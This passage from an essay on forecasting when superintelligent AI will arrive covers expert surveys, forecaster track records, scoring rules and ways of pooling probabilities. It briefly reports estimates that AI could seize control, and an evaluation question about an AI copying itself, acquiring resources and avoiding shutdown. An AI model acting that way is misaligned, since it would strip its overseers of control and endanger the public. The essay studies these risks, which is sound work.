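The one enthusiast raises the mean probability in 2040, and the one doubter lowers it in 2100. The mean therefore reaches low probabilities earlier, and high probabilities later, than the typical person's forecast does. The real answers follow this pattern. The published curve for tasks reaches 20% in 2031 and 80% only in 2110. For occupations, the mean doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because a minority expect full automation to take many centuries, if it comes at all.

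Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations and took the median, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. So the headline year can move from 2047 to 2073 without anyone changing an answer. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is better than the mean, and moderate confidence that it is right to combine the two questions.

The researchers disagree widely, and no method of combining their answers changes that. In Adamczewski's analysis, a quarter of them gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Few of them hold the 2047 estimate that a reader might adopt as "the experts' view".

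### Who answered

AI Impacts' survey had a 15% response rate, so its results could be biased. Suppose half the respondents expect HLMI before a certain year. The true share of people contacted who expect this could be anywhere from 7.5%, if no nonrespondents agree, to 92.5%, if all of them do.

Those extremes are very unlikely. AI Impacts' *FAQ* cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but about 10% was typical for those sent to more than 20,000 people. Another recent survey of AI researchers had a 4% response rate. A low rate biases the results only if the people who answer think differently from those who don't, and the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress.

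AI Impacts also checked which groups were less likely to respond. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average invitee. Researchers who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely, and as a group they expected HLMI sooner, so a representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date.

Critics mostly worry that people who fear AI were keener to take part in the survey. But AI Impacts found that respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, 5%, as everyone else. That finding is about risk, so it doesn't tell us whether people who had thought more about AI expected such machines earlier.

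### Newer panels

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with members of the public and superforecasters, who have a proven record in scored forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports their spring 2026 estimates of when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Superforecasters gave the earliest date, although Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that they had recently been among those predicting the slowest progress.

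The same panel's median date for AGI was 2050. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean analysis of AGI forecasts, gives the definition as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost. These experts therefore expect about twenty years between AI that reliably does a day's programming and AI that does nearly all non-physical work.

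People who chose to join an open forecasting exercise at the start of 2025 expected far faster progress. Their median date for AI better than humans at every cognitive task was 2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Both definitions leave out physical work, so differences in wording can't explain most of the twenty-year gap. Selection probably does, because an invitation from a group known for early dates attracts people who already take early dates seriously.

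*Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* says the panel's average expert gave a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any software engineer and compresses years of research into days or weeks. This widely repeated result needs more caution, because a reader objected that the summary seriously misreports the answers to that question.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

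Some of the best-known forecasters now expect superintelligence much sooner than the surveyed researchers did. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under human control, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he gave a one in three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. One of his reasons is that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that leave people little chance of competing with it.

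Two of Christiano's other estimates are about risk. He puts the chance that AI seizes control next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He also gives a 50% chance of a disastrous outcome if developers press ahead as fast as they can, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. His estimate of the chance that superintelligence arrives next year is a separate figure, more than three times the 10% for takeover.

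Dwarkesh Patel, who conducted the interview, had just changed his mind. Earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. In a November 13 essay, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how quickly AI had progressed in mathematics.

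Patel kept some of his earlier doubts in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He says that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. He thinks it is naive to look at GPT-6 and conclude that it could automate all white-collar work.

Scott Alexander is less certain. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he estimates a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045. He leaves some probability for later dates because he might be "fundamentally wrong about everything", and because some intelligent people expect much slower change.

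Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029, and his median for the full automation of work is 2040, as Patel reports. He also expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Daniel Kokotajlo, his opponent in their November debate, expects superintelligence next year. Erdil's predictions about games and laundry won't do much to settle their disagreement, because someone who expects superintelligence would also expect AI to have those abilities.

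Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, is one of the best-known experts who expect slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), he and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people have to turn new methods into useful products and then reorganise their work around them. They also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting world events, so they disagree directly with people who expect AI to surpass humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

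### Whether experiments hold research back

Once AI can do research, a company could run the equivalent of thousands of extra researchers, but they would have to share the same chips for their experiments. Forecasters disagree about how much the extra researchers could achieve with that limit.

Let L be the amount of research labour and C the computing power for experiments, both measured against today's. If good ideas can partly make up for a shortage of experiments, as in Cotra's calculation, the speed of research might be

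√(L × C)

If every idea needs a large experiment to test it, the speed might be closer to

2 / (1/L + 1/C)

Both formulas give a speed of 1 today. The table shows what happens when labour grows and computing power stays the same.

| Research labour | Speed if ideas can partly replace experiments | Speed if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 1.4x | 1.3x |
| 4 times | 2x | 1.6x |
| 100 times | 10x | 2x |
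| 10,000 times | 100x | 2x |

Under the first formula, automated researchers could produce an intelligence explosion, while under the second they could at most double the speed of research until someone built more chips. Yet the formulas give almost the same results in the top two rows, which are the closest to what anyone has observed so far. METR's estimate for Anthropic, which has a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x, is not precise enough to distinguish between them.

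Alexander says nobody knows how progress behaves when there is far more talent than computing power, and he calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking. He says progress could fizzle out or "go vertical". He favors Eli Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's partly because he can't fully follow the argument that a shortage of computing power won't slow the development of better algorithms.

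A similar dispute concerns time horizons. Lifland and colleagues say that people strongly disagree about whether the trend should bend upwards, and that predictions can differ vastly depending on the answer. Suppose a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) needs a horizon twelve doublings above METR's 27 hours, or about 55 years of full-time work. In each row of this table, the next doubling takes 3.6 months.

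| Each later doubling takes | Time for two doublings | Time for twelve |
|---|---|---|
| 15% less than the one before | 6.7 months | 21 months |
| the same | 7.2 months | 43 months |
| 15% more than the one before | 7.7 months | 104 months |

The first row leads to a SAR in August 2028 and the last to one in mid-2035. But after two doublings, the three paths are only about a month apart, which is less than the error in METR's measurements, so people can look at the same graph next summer and reasonably keep their different forecasts.

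### Whether tests predict real work

The panel's dates of 2030 for a day's programming and 2050 for AGI make sense only if success on well-defined tasks is a poor guide to the rest of a job. Ramez Naam's comparison of test horizons with companies' internal tasks supports this view, as does ordinary experience. One of the readers who objected to Patel's November essay uses AI at work every day and wrote, "this is not what I am seeing at all."

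Alexander sees the same weaknesses but expects them to fade. He thinks AI is already clever enough for most knowledge work, since it can answer questions in quantum physics, but is held back because it gets confused, makes things up and loses track of its situation. His impression, which he admits is subjective, is that these faults are shrinking about as fast as time horizons are growing. He also says his forecast could be wrong because real jobs need continuous learning and memory, and today's workaround of letting models write notes to themselves may not be enough.

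AI research is harder to check than a mathematics problem but easier to check than office work. A training run produces a score that a model can use to check whether an idea worked, but no score shows whether the idea was worth testing. Someone who thinks the checkable part matters most can doubt that AI will soon run an office and still expect it to take over AI research within a few years. Patel's new forecast roughly fits this pattern, with AI matching AI researchers first and experts in other fields later.

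This disagreement should be easier to settle than the one about computing power, because new evidence arrives every month. If companies' internal measures of messy work start to rise as fast as METR's horizons, people who share Naam's view should move their dates earlier. If the gap between the two keeps widening through 2027, Alexander and Patel should move theirs later.

### Adoption, and what the words mean

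Narayanan and Christiano can seem to disagree more than they do, because inventing a technology and adopting it are separate events. Alexander, who estimates the timing of both, gives even odds that less than ten years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. Personal computers took about twenty years to make a similar transition, and AI has so far spread faster. But he also gives even odds that AI will surpass the greatest human geniuses in 90% of fields within four years of being able to do those jobs. He thinks superhuman AI will probably arrive while offices are still adopting human-level AI.

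Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence against an early superintelligence, unless AI can improve only by learning from use in hospitals, factories and courts. In that case, slow adoption would also delay the invention of superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor think the need for real-world experience does limit progress this way. Alexander replies that capable AI could speed up its own adoption by doing the technical work that a company would otherwise have to hire people for. He accepts that regulation could still cause long delays, and puts the delay for Waymo's driverless cars at about five years.

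The choice of words can move even one person's date by a decade. Alexander's median for AI that could do most knowledge work is 2034. Adding his median gaps gives roughly 2038 for AI that surpasses the greatest geniuses and 2044 for AI that could advance technology by a century in a single year. All three might be called "superintelligence" in conversation. (Medians don't add up exactly, so the last two dates are approximate.)

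Some forecasters don't define what they are predicting. Lee points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, lists "AGI 2027" among its nine predictions without defining AGI. In a year's time, supporters and critics of the prediction could look at the same AI systems and disagree about whether it came true.

Differing definitions explain part of the disagreement, and Sarma and colleagues trace the rest to three questions: what current methods can achieve, how quickly AI would change the economy, and how quickly its abilities would grow once it began to improve itself.

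### An experiment in changing minds

Many surveys that seem to be about timing are about danger or policy. For example, Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A researcher could favour this whether they expect superintelligence in 2028 or in 2060.

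The most careful study of why informed people disagree, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), was also about risk. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposite views. The worried group, made up of experts in the field, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave a 0.12% chance. The institute asked the two groups to work together to find questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

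Neither group moved far towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer to a question that good would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups on average, or one percentage point out of twenty.

Bayes' rule helps explain why. Suppose evaluators found such an AI, and both groups agreed that this was 20 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that was not. The sceptics' estimate would rise from 0.12% to 2.3% and the worried group's from 20% to 83%, so the two would be further apart. Reassuring results would bring the estimates closer together, but mostly by lowering the worried group's, since the sceptics' is already close to zero.

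The groups were much closer about the distant future. When the institute asked about the next thousand years and included other severe harms, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. This question covered more kinds of harm than the one about 2100, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable. But people who give a 30% chance to severe harm over a thousand years and 0.12% to catastrophe by 2100 seem to doubt mainly that AI will become so dangerous so soon. The disagreement about risk that the study was designed to explain was therefore at least partly about timing.

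## Weighing and combining forecasts

Ege Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. Both have studied the question for years and know each other's arguments. Someone who can't tell which of them is right still needs a single probability to plan with.

### When equals disagree

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they have the same evidence and are equally good at judging it. In David Christensen's 2007 example, two friends who have always been equally good at mental arithmetic work out each diner's share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Christensen thinks that, until they check, each should consider the other's answer as likely to be right as their own.

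Adam Elga reached the same conclusion that year and called it the equal-weight view. Suppose you trust your own verdicts a little more than a peer's, and the two of you judge a hundred close horse races. Each time you disagree, you conclude that your peer probably made the mistake. By the end you seem to have a long record of being the better judge, even though you never learned the results of the races. Elga thinks this is absurd, and that you can avoid it only by giving your peer's verdicts the same weight as your own.

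Giving two credences equal weight usually means averaging them, so a person who considered Erdil and Kokotajlo peers would settle at 35% or a little higher. But the equal weight view doesn't require averaging in every case. If the friend in the restaurant announces a share larger than the whole bill, you can ignore it, because you would have said beforehand that such an answer is nearly always a mistake.

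Thomas Kelly objects that the equal-weight view leaves out the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 30%, but two forecasters misread it, one as 70% and the other as 90%. They learn of each other's estimates and settle on 80%. On the equal-weight view they have responded properly to the disagreement, although they have only averaged two mistakes. Kelly thinks a reasonable credence depends on the original evidence as well as on what peers make of it, so a forecaster who read the evidence correctly should move less than one who misread it.

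Kelly's view is hard to apply because both people think they read the evidence correctly. It helps most when someone can point to the mistake. The AI Futures Project's April 2025 model assumed that improvements in AI software don't get harder to find, and a critic who had spotted this had no reason to move their own date halfway toward the model's. A reader who can't follow the models can't spot such mistakes, and should give the forecasts close to equal weight.

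Elga also noticed that people who disagree about one large question tend to disagree about many related ones. For example, Erdil thinks high test scores are a poor guide to real work, while Kokotajlo relies heavily on time horizons. Each can conclude that the other is wrong about those questions, and is therefore less likely than he is to be right about when superintelligent AI will arrive. An onlooker with no opinion on those questions can't dismiss either man for this reason.

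### Forecasters who share sources

Adding forecasters helps only if they contribute new information or reasoning. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman described a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says. They would agree whether the guru was right or wrong, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

AI forecasters are less obedient than that, but they read the same METR charts and talk to each other. If n forecasters are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, then averaging them is as good as averaging this many independent forecasters:

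n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, twenty forecasters are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones (20/10.5), and a thousand are equivalent to slightly fewer than 2. Adding one person who uses different sources, such as someone who studies how hospitals adopt software, could therefore improve the average more than adding a hundred who follow the same charts.

One way to find out how much forecasters rely on the same evidence is to ask each of them what they would predict if METR's time horizons turned out to be badly wrong. If ten forecasters would all move their dates by several years, much of their agreement comes from METR's data.

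### The Brier score

Equal weight is a starting point for people who seem equally reliable. Past forecasts can show that they aren't, provided there is a fair way to score them. The usual one is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

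Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 on every question, and one who is certain and wrong scores 1 on that question. The overall score is the average across many questions.

Exaggerating or hedging doesn't help. If a forecaster believes the chance is p but reports f, the score they should expect is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The forecaster controls only the last term, which is smallest when f equals p.

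A forecaster's score on a single question can mislead. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so the two groups got Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. But someone who gives a 2.3% chance to each of 43 unrelated events should expect about one of them to happen.

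### The 2022 tournament

Those forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making predictions and trying to persuade each other. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to results that AI later achieved.

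| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The last column is a likelihood ratio for trusting the experts over the superforecasters about AI. Counted as one surprise, the four results have a combined ratio of about 3. All four depended on language models improving faster than people expected, and anyone who foresaw that would have done better on every row. Multiplying the four ratios would count that surprise four times and give 65, which would nearly settle which group to trust.

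Both groups were too optimistic on the same tournament's questions about climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also further off than superforecasters on the price of hydrogen made with renewable power. The experts seem to have expected more from new technology in general, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

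Across all the settled questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups didn't beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but still didn't clearly beat the rule that trends would continue.

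### The LEAP panel and Todd's scoring

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month to compare the same people's forecasts with what happens. In spring 2026 it asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best model at the time could complete tasks of an hour and a half. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

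The panel's date for AGI needs careful reading. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, a median date of 2050. The chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%, not 50%, and the date with even odds is around 2057. (Combining two medians like this is only approximate.)

Asking what the panel will agree on lets the institute settle the question later, but the answers then mix beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* raises this problem with another question, about how fast AI will progress by 2030. The institute had reported the answers to that question as plain probabilities of each scenario. It corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings held.

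In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd, a LEAP member, scored a wider set of forecasts covering 18 months and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public did worst, and AI experts did somewhat better. Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most of the panel's, but several were still far too low. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

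Todd gives two reasons. AI progress had sped up by early 2025, and he didn't know whether it would stay fast or return to the older pace, so he often forecast halfway between the two. He also misjudged how very low scores rise. Steady progress tends to multiply them, so a rise from 2% to 4% should have led him to expect a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%.

Todd and most others correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

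The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054, slightly later than in the 2023 survey. AI solved one of the prize problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, two months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Forecasters with much more recent information did little better. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one that year.

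The exact terms of a forecasting question still matter. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), a question on a public forecasting site, had a median forecast of December 2035. A proof counts only if the AI worked independently and a peer-reviewed journal published it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't count because a mathematician worked on it with Claude, and a journal could take years to publish the other proof.

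### How the choice of forecasts changes the winner

Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario of AI up to 2026 that he published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The *AI 2027* website credits it with anticipating models that reason in writing before they answer, American restrictions on chip exports, and $100 million training runs. Williams, though sceptical, agrees that it has held up surprisingly well.

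The scenario also contained errors, and in some cases it predicted too little progress. Kokotajlo had AI matching human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero already ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. Selection is a bigger reason for caution. People remember this scenario because so much of it came true, and few could name another one from 2021. We would need to know how many people wrote such scenarios to judge how much of its success was luck.

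Company leaders look accurate or hopeless depending on who keeps score. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a site that records the loudest public predictions, had settled five by September and marked four as wrong. Three were by company leaders:

- Elon Musk wrote on X in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote on his blog in January 2025 that the first AI agents "may" join the workforce that year.
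- Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months.

Todd thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic. He says someone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done pretty well. A prediction that comes true late is wrong in the ledger but nearly right by Todd's standard. His standard is more useful for choosing a date for superintelligence, because it gives a correction to apply to the next prediction.

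Neither way can give these leaders a Brier score, because "probably" and "may" are not probabilities. If Altman meant 40%, his prediction was reasonable even though the ledger marks it wrong. The ledger's only success is Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction of the Olympiad gold medal, made in a disagreement with Paul Christiano. But Yudkowsky had given it only a probability of at least 16%, against Christiano's 8%, so he may still have thought it unlikely.

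The verdict on a forecast can also depend on when it is scored. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) graded a well-known 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In June 2026, it found AI revenue well behind the roughly $100 billion a year he had sketched, with even the most generous count at about $60 billion. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in July.

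Forecasters who choose their own questions can also bias the result unintentionally. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra picked ten tasks that AI might learn to do during the year. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra's own August review, found that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted. AI was well ahead of the forecast in mathematics, but there was no known case of an AI organising a wedding for a hundred guests. Cotra had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and notes that this also makes them easier for AI.

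### From test scores to superintelligence

Hardly any long-range forecasts about AI have been resolved. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, and domain experts gave 9%, though Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that only five domain experts answered. For an "advanced AI" that could, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test, the median date was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among domain experts. Aschenbrenner's predictions of an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 are still open.

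We have to judge forecasters of superintelligence mostly by how well they predicted test scores and revenue. That works only if the same skill, or the same correct belief, makes people accurate about both those measures and superintelligence. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk. Similarly, among the 2025 forecasters Epoch AI studied, those who gave early dates were about as accurate as those who gave late ones.

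A forecaster who is accurate one year may not be accurate the next. Cotra came third out of 421 in the 2025 contest, but her forecast for 2026 looked much too low within two months.

The recent misses may also amount to a single error. Forecasters could have expected too little of FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro, time horizons and revenue because they believed the faster progress since 2024 wouldn't last. Someone who expected it to last would then have been right four times for one reason. That record is a good reason to listen to them about whether the fast trend will continue, but a weaker reason to trust their view of how high test scores have to go before AI can run a research laboratory alone, which none of these questions tested.

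In the tournament's forecasts about Bostrom, for example, weighting the two groups equally gives an average of 5%, halfway between the experts' 9% and the other group's 1%. If we treat the four AI results as a single surprise with a ratio of 3, experts get three-quarters of the weight and the average is 7%. If we treat the results as independent, experts get nearly all the weight and the average is 8.9%. Even 7% may lean too far towards the experts, because it assumes that being right about exam questions in 2025 is fully relevant to forecasting AGI in 2030. Cotra makes a similar point about the August review. Early milestones were arriving ahead of schedule, but this didn't "mechanically" raise Cotra's probabilities for the largest ones.

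A good general forecasting record does not guarantee a good forecast of when superintelligent AI will arrive. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions on four forecasting platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the crowds had predicted, but the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

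### Pooling 2%, 20% and 60%

Suppose three forecasters give a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029 a 2%, a 20% and a 60% chance, and you have no reason to prefer any of them. The obvious way to combine these is the arithmetic mean:

(0.02 + 0.20 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.27

The main alternative is to convert each probability to odds, multiply them, and take the cube root, which gives the geometric mean of the odds:

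(1/49 × 1/4 × 3/2)^(1/3) = 0.197

Odds of 0.197 are a probability of 0.197/1.197, or 16%. The median, 20%, lies between the two.

The arithmetic mean is appropriate when you think one of the three forecasters has the right view of the world but you don't know which. Each then has a one-third chance of being right, and the laws of probability give a combined forecast of 27%. The arithmetic mean also works for a whole timeline, because if each forecaster's probabilities for different periods add up to 100%, so do the averages. With the geometric mean of odds, the results may not add up to 100%. For example, if one forecaster gives 60% to a SAR before 2029, 20% to one from 2029 to 2034, and 20% to later or never, and another gives 2%, 20% and 78%, pooling each period separately gives 15%, 20% and 48%, which add up to only 83%.

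The geometric mean is more sensitive to small probabilities than the arithmetic mean. If the lowest forecaster said 0.02% instead of 2%, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 27.3% to 26.7%, while the geometric mean would fall from 16% to 4%. This larger drop is right if the forecaster has strong evidence for such a low number. But if they were careless about the difference between 2% and 0.02%, as most people are, one person's carelessness has cut the pooled estimate by three-quarters. A single forecast of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, regardless of the other forecasts.

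Its main advantage appears when new evidence arrives. Suppose an AI passes a test and all three forecasters agree that the result has a likelihood ratio of 3. Their probabilities rise to 6%, 43% and 82%.

| Order of steps | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Pool, before the test | 27% | 16% |
| Each forecaster updates, then pool | 43% | 37% |
| Pool, then update the pooled figure | 53% | 37% |

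With the geometric mean, it makes no difference whether you combine the forecasts before or after updating on the test, a property statisticians call external Bayesianity. With the arithmetic mean, the two answers differ by ten points, because the test was also evidence about the forecasters. If a pass had a 60% chance with a SAR coming before 2029 and a 20% chance without one, the forecaster at 60% gave a pass a 44% chance, while the one at 2% gave it a 21% chance. After the pass, Bayes' rule moves the three forecasters' weights from a third each to 22% for the lowest, 30% for the middle one and 47% for the highest. The arithmetic mean of the updated forecasts with those weights is 53%, so the two orders agree if you also update the weights.

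An average also can't exceed the highest forecast, which is sometimes too low. Suppose two people start at 10%, and each sees different evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, which moves them both to 25%. If you know their evidence was independent, you should multiply the original odds by both ratios, which gives 50%. Moving the average further from 50% partly corrects for this, and Ville Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that averaging the log odds and then making this adjustment improved forecasts of geopolitical events. But if the two people saw the same evidence, the right answer is still 25%. People who forecast AI share so much of their evidence that there is little reason to adjust the average much.

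You can weight forecasts by multiplying each probability by its weight and summing the results, or by raising each person's odds to the power of their weight and multiplying the results. The weights must add up to 1.

| Weights on 2%, 20% and 60% | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| One-third each | 27% | 16% |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 19% | 9% |
| 20%, 30%, 50% | 36% | 27% |

Changing the weights changes the pooled forecast at least as much as changing the formula does. For a SAR, the arithmetic mean seems the better default, because the three forecasters probably disagree about how AI research works and not just about a few pieces of evidence. But if the right plan at 16% differs from the right plan at 27%, the forecasts are too far apart for pooling to decide between them, and asking the forecasters for their reasons would help more than a better formula.

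Leaving out poor forecasters can matter more than any of this. In a summer 2026 contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus, a team made from the ten best AI systems finished an average of only 0.26 points a question behind ten professional forecasters, while a team made from all 274 systems finished 12 points behind (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Forecasters of superintelligence are harder to sort by skill because nobody has a track record on that question.

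### AI forecasting systems

On ordinary questions, asking an AI is now a good alternative to weighing human experts' forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its continuing test. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction platforms.

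Metaculus' contests show the same trend. The professionals' lead over the best AI team fell from 20 points a question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. It then fell to 0.26 in the summer. Neither of the 2026 gaps was statistically significant, but four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system in the summer. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) gave up the view he had published a year earlier, that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people. He now works with an AI forecasting company.

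How good AI forecasting systems look also depends on whom they are compared with. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that one system finished 33rd in a spring tournament with 1,130 human entrants, in the top 3%. But among the 54 people who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, 33rd place is below the middle.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim that AI systems forecast as well as superforecasters. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the question, but its objections are specific. ForecastBench compares new AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024. Those superforecasters worked mostly alone, though they do better in teams, and seldom updated their forecasts. The institute that runs ForecastBench acknowledges that the comparison grows less reliable with time and plans a new round.

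The other objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. On questions from prediction markets, ForecastBench shows them the current price, and an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 entrants and found none that reliably beat the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest.

An AI system can sensibly use a good market price when there is one, but no market on superintelligence has a proven record. The system would therefore have to rely largely on published forecasts from people such as Kokotajlo, Erdil and the LEAP panel. Adding its forecast to a pool that already includes theirs probably counts them twice.

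The questions on which AI systems have proved themselves are also shorter-term than this one and different in kind. Metaculus (2026) scored its spring contest on 297 questions that would be settled between January and May. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) argued that even excellent human forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Most timelines are also conditional on nobody slowing AI down, and Alexander reports that about a year ago AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on unconditional ones. They have probably improved since, but the experts he spoke to thought they were still behind the best superforecasters.

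Alexander says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. A reader could correct for this by moving the forecasters' dates earlier, much as Todd adjusts company leaders' estimates in the opposite direction, stretching six months to as much as eighteen. Moving dates earlier would have worked in 2025 and 2026, but it would fail in the first year that progress slowed. Forecasters, human or AI, who have learned only from years of acceleration may be slow to notice the change.

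## Acting on a low probability of a very large change

People who don't expect their house to burn down still buy fire insurance because the premium is small and a fire would ruin them. Similarly, how to respond to a pooled forecast of 16% or 27% for superintelligence depends not just on the probability but also on what is at stake and on the benefits and drawbacks of any precaution.

### Keeping the stakes out of the credence

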